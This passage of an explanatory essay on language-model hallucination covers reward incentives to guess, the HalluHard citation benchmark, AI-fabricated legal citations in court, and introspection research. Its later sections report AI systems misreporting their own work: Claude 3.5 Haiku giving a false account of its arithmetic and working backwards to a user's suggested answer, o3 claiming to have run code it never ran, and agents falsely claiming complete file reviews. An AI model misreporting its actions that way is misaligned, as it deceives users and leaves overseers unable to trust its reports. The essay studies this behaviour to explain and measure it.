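| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all questions. If so, it consists mostly of abstentions. OpenAI had trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than o1, and o3 was right more often but also wrong twice as often. The system card suggests that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. It attributes o4-mini's result partly to a small model's limited knowledge and calls for more research into the cause. The incentive argument predicts this shift from abstaining to answering. However, o3 and o1 differ in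 many ways, and nobody outside the company can vary the reward alone to test its effect.

Later results on PersonQA don't show a steady trend. In August 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 49% for its open model gpt-oss-120b and 53% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In the same document, it reported 36% for o4-mini, twelve points lower than in April, so differences of that size can come from the set-up. GPT-5-mini, released the same week, instead abstained on most SimpleQA questions.

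Post-training can also encourage fabrication without any grading. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained a Google model to reproduce example answers to questions and varied how many of those answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had learned earlier, and stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. One interpretation is that examples containing new facts teach a model to produce an answer whether or not it has one stored.

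### Changing the reward

Experiments that vary the reward or the training questions are better evidence than comparisons between finished products. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao (2025) trained models on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested them on problems with no answer, such as those missing a necessary number. The training could cut refusals by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set and the models were rewarded for refusing them, much of the caution returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This shows fairly directly that rewarding correct answers can train a model out of abstaining. However, a model can check whether the prompt is missing evidence, which is easier than knowing whether it has learned someone's birthday.

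*TruthRL* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same rule as the net score. Models trained this way hallucinated less on factual questions than models trained with a reward based only on whether the answer was right.

Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) reward calibration in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

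reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Because p² grows with p, it also does best to give its most probable answer. At 30%, an honest report scores 0.09 on average, and claiming certainty scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning damaged calibration, while this reward improved it without a loss of accuracy. The model still answers every question, though, so someone has to read the confidence and decide when to ignore the answer.

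Together, these experiments are good evidence that the reward affects how often a model guesses, but they don't show that companies choose rewards because of leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues' test with the consistency check doesn't show this either, because it didn't observe any developer's choice. It shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to reject the check. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, and DeepSeek's update to V4 Flash reduced wrong answers with no gain in accuracy. Developers can evidently act against the incentive, but we would need their internal records to know how often they follow it.

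Developers could intervene earlier and make pretraining more tolerant of "I don't know". Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, warned in IBM Think against expecting too much from this. Researchers don't fully understand why the standard loss works so well for producing whole documents, so changing it might make models worse overall.

### Do users want a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argues that the incentive to guess comes from customers rather than benchmarks. He says people want confident answers to any question, and fast, overconfident replies are cheaper to produce than slow, uncertain ones. In his Live Science essay, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects that they would make the user's experience worse. If he is right,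 changing how benchmarks are scored would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

Erik Velldal, a language-technology researcher at the University of Oslo, disagrees in part. He says in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* that people want clear answers but not wrong ones, and that a model which declines too often out of caution wouldn't be useful either. Neither he nor Xing cites data on how users react. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which were chosen to be hard for language models. People who ask about recipes and spreadsheets would see far fewer refusals.

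Xing's point about cost is right for the consistency check, which triples the number of calls, but it is weaker as a general claim. GPT-5-mini abstained on SimpleQA without generating a second answer, and in the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, a model's activity contained usable signals before it had written a word. Kalai and colleagues go further, saying that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in that language, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

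Another objection is theoretical. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) include binary grading among four sources of hallucination but argue, on much the same grounds as Xu and colleagues, that hallucination would be inevitable anyway. Kalai and his co-authors reply that a model can abstain, but they acknowledge a gap in their own theory. It sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining, with no category for answers such as "sometime in autumn" or "I would guess 1833", which are often the most useful.

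The strongest objection to open rubrics is that real users almost never state a penalty. Someone who asks for the weight limit of a lift doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could learn to follow thresholds perfectly in tests and still guess whenever a prompt doesn't contain one. Kalai and colleagues admit that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this way. They suggest that such tests could score each question by the harm an error would do. This would measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but agreeing on those harms is difficult.

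Without a scoring rule in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. Gemini was also far more accurate, so it had less reason to abstain, but when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Developers set this default behavior in post-training, and most users will never change it.

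## Citations in expert conversations: real sources with invented content

A web search tool lets a model look up facts instead of recalling them, and cite sources that readers can check. Search reduces fabrication considerably, but it works better against invented sources than against invented content. Dongyang Fan and colleagues measured both in *HalluHard*, a benchmark from February 2026. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions from memory, 38.6% of its claims had a reference that didn't exist or had wrong details. With web search, that fell to 7.0%, and the share of claims that the cited source didn't fully support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

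### How the conversations work

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions draw on published clinical guidelines.

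After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers. In law, for example, every question includes an instruction to cite a source at the end of each sentence that relies on one.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. For these subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, where answers rarely cite anything, it is the share of answers that contain at least one invented package, installation command or function. For example, an answer that calls "read_jsonl" from the Python library pandas fails because pandas has no such function.

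### One claim, two checks

In one of the researchers' examples, a model generates a claim about SimpleQA, the quiz that o4-mini and GPT-5-mini took. The claim is that the quiz contains challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge, and the model cites the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA.

A judge, which is a language model with web search, first checks whether the reference is real by looking for the paper and comparing the details. The paper exists and the citation is correct, so the claim passes this check.

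The second check is whether the paper supports the claim. The judge fetches the full text, selects the passages closest to the claim (up to about 1,500 words) and compares the claim with them. According to the paper, the correct answers should not change over time, which contradicts "time-sensitive". The rest of the description is accurate, but one wrong detail is enough for the claim to fail.

A reader who looked up this citation would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read it to notice the mistake. An invented paper is easier to catch because a search for its title finds nothing.

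### What web search changed

The two failure rates overlap, because a claim with an invented source usually fails the second check as well. Subtracting the reference failures from all failed claims leaves the claims that cite a real source without full support from it. These are the results for research questions:

| Model | All failed claims | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, unsupported claim |
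|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search halved the figure in the last column for Opus but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. Even with search, about half of the claims for which GPT-5.2 cited a real source lacked full support. Without search, some of these claims might have had an invented reference, in which case search replaced it with a real source that didn't fully support the claim.

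The difference between the two models may come from what they cited. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. So GPT-5.2 may have cited papers it had only partly seen, while Opus cited pages it could read. If so, the table doesn't show that Opus was more faithful to what it had read.

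Models can also make errors when the right text is in the prompt. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant text still frequently contradict it or add unsupported information. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and putting them in the prompt.) In the test with pairs of scientists, however, adding both profiles to the prompt nearly eliminated errors. That task required only a choice between two names, while a long answer contains many details that each need support. HalluHard scores the finished answer, so it can't distinguish errors about text the model had read from errors about text it hadn't.

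Across all four subjects, search lowered the average rate, but not in every subject:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

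GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law with search, and Opus in programming, though both differences are small enough to be chance. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the 30% for Opus as incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. The 30% averages three percentages of claims with one percentage of whole answers, so it isn't the probability that a given statement is wrong.

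### Model size, reasoning and later turns

Larger models had lower hallucination rates on HalluHard. Without search, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Anthropic's three model sizes followed the same order, from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, more capable models often had higher hallucination rates. Part of the difference comes from the denominators. HalluHard divides by all checked claims, so a model that gets more facts right has a lower rate even if it makes up an answer just as often when it lacks the correct one.

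Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5.2's average failure rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

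Fan and colleagues suggest that longer answers create more risk because they contain more claims. Longer answers do tend to contain more errors, but the share of claims that are wrong rises only if the extra claims are wrong more often than the rest. In programming, length matters directly, because one invented function makes the whole answer fail, no matter how many others are real.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, much as GPT-4 defended a wrong first answer about prime numbers. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later answers. Opus repeated only 10 of 256, which seems too few to explain much of a rise.

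The follow-up questions may be another cause. In law, the simulated user's instructions are to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions are probably harder to answer correctly. In programming, the rate fell in later turns. The researchers found that those conversations typically narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which left the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

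### Obscure papers and invented ones

The high rates could mean that models fabricate freely or that the questions need obscure knowledge. To test these explanations, the researchers wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure real things and others about things that don't exist. For questions about art and research, they used the same templates for both kinds. One question asked for the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, of a real blood plasma donor study with six citations. Another asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which is not a real paper.

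Models abstained more often on the invented papers and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. The scoring alone would produce the opposite pattern, because a guessed author can be correct only if the paper exists.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the obscure items had left some trace in the training data, which prompted the models to guess. This explanation fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers, but HalluHard didn't examine the models' internal activity, so the two cases match only in behaviour. Some of the invented names, such as "Mount Everbriar", may also sound made up.

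The same idea could explain why content failures outnumber reference failures. A paper's title appears in many reference lists, but the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself. Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts seen once barely applies to famous titles, but it may apply to the papers' contents. Programming gives a similar hint, since GPT-5 failed on 28.7% of the Python answers and 62.0% of those in Elixir, a much less widely used language.

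### A hard test with a strict judge

The researchers designed HalluHard to be hard because models were already scoring near the maximum on older tests. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1%, close to the maximum achievable, since about 3% of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate could be as low as about 1%, even without browsing. Both figures come from 2025 and neither is based on ordinary conversations, but they show how strongly the choice of questions affects the rate. A HalluHard score of 30% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong about recipes or travel plans.

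The demand for citations also makes the test harder. A model without search has to produce references from memory for nearly everything it states, which few users would ask for. HalluHard doesn't count admissions of uncertainty as hallucinations, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by stating less. Checking the same number of claims from each answer doesn't prevent this, because a cautious model can still make safer claims.

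The judge is fairly reliable about references and less so about content. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. In law, another person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content.

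If the judge were wrong about 12% of content decisions and always in the same direction, the true rate for Opus with search could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%. The published examples include errors in both directions, which would partly cancel out. The judge rejected one real article because the citation ended on page 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample classroom questions that the book doesn't contain. It accepted a general rule about puns that the model attributed to a trademark case, though the court never stated it.

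Many failed claims are therefore much less serious than an invented paper, and an unsupported claim can still be true. But a citation implies that the source supports the claim. When the source doesn't, the citation misleads the reader about what the source says, even if the claim is true.

### Fabricated authorities in court

Lawyers have filed briefs containing both kinds of error. *United States of America v. John C. Farris*, an opinion issued by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit on 3 April 2026, concerns a Kentucky defendant whose lawyer used AI to write his briefs. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the opening brief contained three quotations that did not appear in the sources it named. The briefs also misrepresented two of the court's own rulings, from 2013 and 2022. One clue that the lawyer had used AI was the file name,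 "CoCounsel Skills Results". The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

CoCounsel is a product for lawyers from the legal research service Westlaw. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case alongside a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from that study, and Opus with search failed on 33.0% of its legal claims. The two studies used different scoring methods, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but both found many errors in legal answers despite retrieval.

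Other filings cite cases that don't exist. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the same appeals court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. Some of their other citations didn't contain the quoted words, and some didn't support the point. A web search can also introduce a fake case. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report about a British prosecutor who relied on an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

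Asking a model to correct its own citations doesn't replace reading the cases. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were absent from the rulings or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

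In the same article, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin says that legal citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a model to imitate. A model can learn the pattern of party names, volume, page and year from thousands of examples, but a citation can fit that pattern even if the case doesn't exist.

Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in October, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. We can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations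 went unnoticed.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, since American courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and 526 in all of 2025. Both can be true if the number of new cases peaked early in 2026. The counts for the latest quarters are also incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases are recorded for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier periods.

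Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which is plausible because search greatly reduces invented references. But a court can detect an invented case by failing to find it, whereas someone has to read the opinion to notice that a real case has been misdescribed. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in American filings and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader. If search tools lead models to cite real cases with unsupported descriptions instead of inventing cases, the number of detected errors could fall faster than the number of false claims.

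## A sum done correctly and explained wrongly

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, but it explains its method wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the sum in one word, Haiku correctly answered 95. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But the attribution graph for the answer shows a different method. This is closer to clinical confabulation than an invented birthday is, because the model succeeds at a task and then makes up an explanation of how it did so.

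### Two paths to 95

One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5.

Haiku needs both paths because the estimate is too rough to distinguish 95 from 94, and 85 has the same last digit as 95. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer, so the estimate can be off by several units without making the sum wrong. The estimate also makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8, which the school method does by carrying the 1.

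Haiku's explanation is therefore partly right. Like most people, Haiku has memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The part about carrying is false, although the graph shows only some of what the model computes and can't completely rule out a carry elsewhere.

The lookup feature is also active in text without a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature in Haiku itself with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

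### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain in different ways. Training strengthens any computation that correctly completes "36 + 59 =", but to predict what follows "How did you get that?", the model needs to imitate the explanations in its training text, where teachers, textbooks and pupils describe carrying the 1. No text described Haiku's own method, because nobody knew it until researchers examined the model's internal computations.

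Post-training probably wouldn't correct this. A person rating Haiku's explanation would see a valid method with the right numbers. A truthful answer, such as "I estimated about 92 and knew that it ended in 5", might get a lower rating because it sounds like a lucky guess. To reward the truthful answer, a developer would have to compare it with the model's internal activity.

The published graph traces only the answer "95", so this account of Haiku's explanation about carrying is an inference. Haiku may also have treated the question as a request for a method that gives 95, which is often what a teacher wants. But it replied in the first person and the past tense, and its reply is false as a report of what it had done.

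In a more damaging example from the same study, the researchers asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps and claimed that a calculator, which it didn't have, gave 0.8 for the cosine. The graph indicates that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. The real cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. A reader would take Haiku's steps for an independent check of the hand calculation.

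A long explanation can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with hints to the answer and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was substantially longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. The models were also less likely to mention the hints they used on harder questions.

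### Stockings and a snow shovel

People also give confident explanations of processes they can't observe. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

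Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by inferring what would plausibly cause it. In some of their other experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same reasons as the participants, so having made the choice gave participants no advantage in explaining it. Haiku's account of its sum is similar, because anyone who knows school arithmetic could have written it after seeing "36 + 59 = 95".

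Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, P.S., a picture of a chicken claw on the side that reaches the left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene on the side that reaches the right. His right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken, and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which gave this explanation, could see that he had chosen the shovel but hadn't seen the snow scene.

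P.S. and Haiku both explained a result without describing what had produced it, and neither gave any sign that something was missing. But surgery had cut the connection that P.S. needed, and nothing comparable separates Haiku's explanation from its addition. When a transformer writes a later word, its attention heads can draw on internal activity from earlier in the conversation, including when it worked out the sum. At least some of that information is probably available to the model, but it hasn't been trained to report it.

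The comparison also fails for addition itself. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are about influences that people don't notice, but carrying the 1 is a deliberate step that a pupil can usually report correctly. Readers who know how people add therefore have a good reason to believe Haiku's false explanation that it carried the 1.

### Reports that match the model's internal state

A model's self-report can be correct by chance or by imitation, so accuracy alone doesn't show introspection. Comsa and Shanahan argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They accept a modest form of introspection in which a model works out its own temperature setting by reasoning. Haiku's claim that it carried a digit isn't introspection by their standard, because the carry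 didn't happen and so can't have caused the report.

To test for such a causal link, researchers can change the internal state, as in the experiments on familiar names. They add the pattern of activity for a concept during an unrelated conversation and ask whether the model detects an "injected thought". The concept doesn't appear in the conversation, so the model can't identify it from the text. According to the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), half of the trials are controls without an injection. Controls are essential because a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every injection. Researchers also check whether the model names the right concept.

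Jack Lindsey reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that Claude models can sometimes do this. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injection in the control trials, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for its successes, but the low success rate limits the ability's usefulness. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

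In another of his experiments, he wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that reply, it more often answered that it had meant the word and gave a reason. The model must have drawn on its earlier internal activity to judge whether the word was its own, but the reason was made up, like P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed.

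Results also depend on how researchers ask. In the simplest set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of "Yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. This rise suggests that the injection affected the answer, but a user would almost always have read "no" either way.

Models can also describe some tendencies they have learned. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the chosen option was always the riskier one. The training examples never used the word "risk" or described the model. When asked about itself afterwards, with no examples of its choices in the prompt, a model trained this way described itself as risk-seeking. Training may have shifted the model towards a bold character, which affected both its choices and its self-description. If so, the trait the model described would still have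 caused the description, but the model wouldn't have observed itself making any decision.

A general attitude to risk has an ordinary name, as does an injected concept such as bread, and people in the training text often describe both. Haiku's addition, by contrast, consists of several partial computations that no one in the training text describes. A model's success at reporting an injected concept or its attitude to risk is therefore weak evidence that it could report how it adds.

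### Claims to have run code

Models also give false accounts of actions outside the network. In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, an independent research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tools, so any claim to have run code was false. Human testers and a second language model conversed with it, and the team searched the transcripts for such claims.

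o3 often claimed to have run Python code, in some conversations on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user asked for a large random prime number, it gave one and claimed to have tested it with a program. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, and o3 blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that there had been no test.

OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about using code more often than its GPT models did. But the researchers had looked for conversations that would bring out this behaviour, so their counts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

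They offered several possible causes but did not test them. Rewarding only correct final answers may encourage guessing, and pretending to use a code tool may have helped the model reach correct answers on some training tasks. OpenAI also removed the hidden reasoning from earlier turns before the model wrote its next reply, a possible cause specific to these models. If a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model could see the number but not the reasoning, much as P.S. could see the shovel but not the snow. This could explain why o3 defended its claims with invented details, but not why it made the first claim, since its current reasoning was still available then.

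According to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Like SWE-bench, evaluations of tool use usually score only the outcome. As *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, a made-up tool result therefore scores the same as an honest report of failure if both end in a wrong answer.

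Some false claims may not be confabulation. Halstead and Westover describe OpenAI's o3-mini claiming to have done tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out an algorithm step by step exactly as written. Its reasoning sometimes showed an intention to mislead the user, and confabulation by definition involves no such intention. Written reasoning isn't a fully reliable record either, but a stated plan to deceive is better evidence of intent than the false claim alone.

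### Files the agent never opened

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a long task. The software records every command, so researchers can compare the agent's final report with that record. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files could fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

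In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27% or so, it didn't mention the gap. These are results for some of the models, in 100 runs each:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
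| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Only the last column counts hallucinations in the sense of false statements. Grok 4.6 did best by that measure, although it gave the user no warning in more than half of its runs.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

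The agent's context contained the record of what it had opened, so lack of access can't explain these claims as it might explain Haiku's. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some agents may have lost track of a long record, as models did in HalluWorld, but that probably wasn't the main cause, because it would be expected to produce false claims mostly from agents that had missed a file or two.

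Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce this. A grader that can't check the work may score a claim of full completion above an honest admission of unfinished work, so the model learns to claim completion. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always finishes them and never learns that a claim of completion should depend on the work. False claims would then appear only on longer tasks. They didn't test either explanation. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem in o3, but they still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The test tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

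In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Each report contained about six checkable claims, so a considerably smaller share of individual claims was false or unsupported.

They also classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. Only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. Invention like that Transluce found in o3 was therefore uncommon among these claims. More often, the agent had done real work and drawn a conclusion that the work didn't support, as Haiku did when it added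 a false claim about carrying to a correct fact about 6 and 9.

A second check can catch many of these errors. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of the ones they had identified. With instructions based on their classification, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This is further evidence that the information needed for an accurate report is usually available.

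Developers' own tests show large improvements since o3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that when prompts called for abilities the model didn't have, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided fabrication 26.0% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 84.8%. Earlier Claude models had often written out fake commands along with their fake results. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra and, when a search tool was unavailable, failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and these ratios don't show how often Astra still makes false claims.

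Progress hasn't been steady. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's finding, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A test that counts only false statements would not detect that change.
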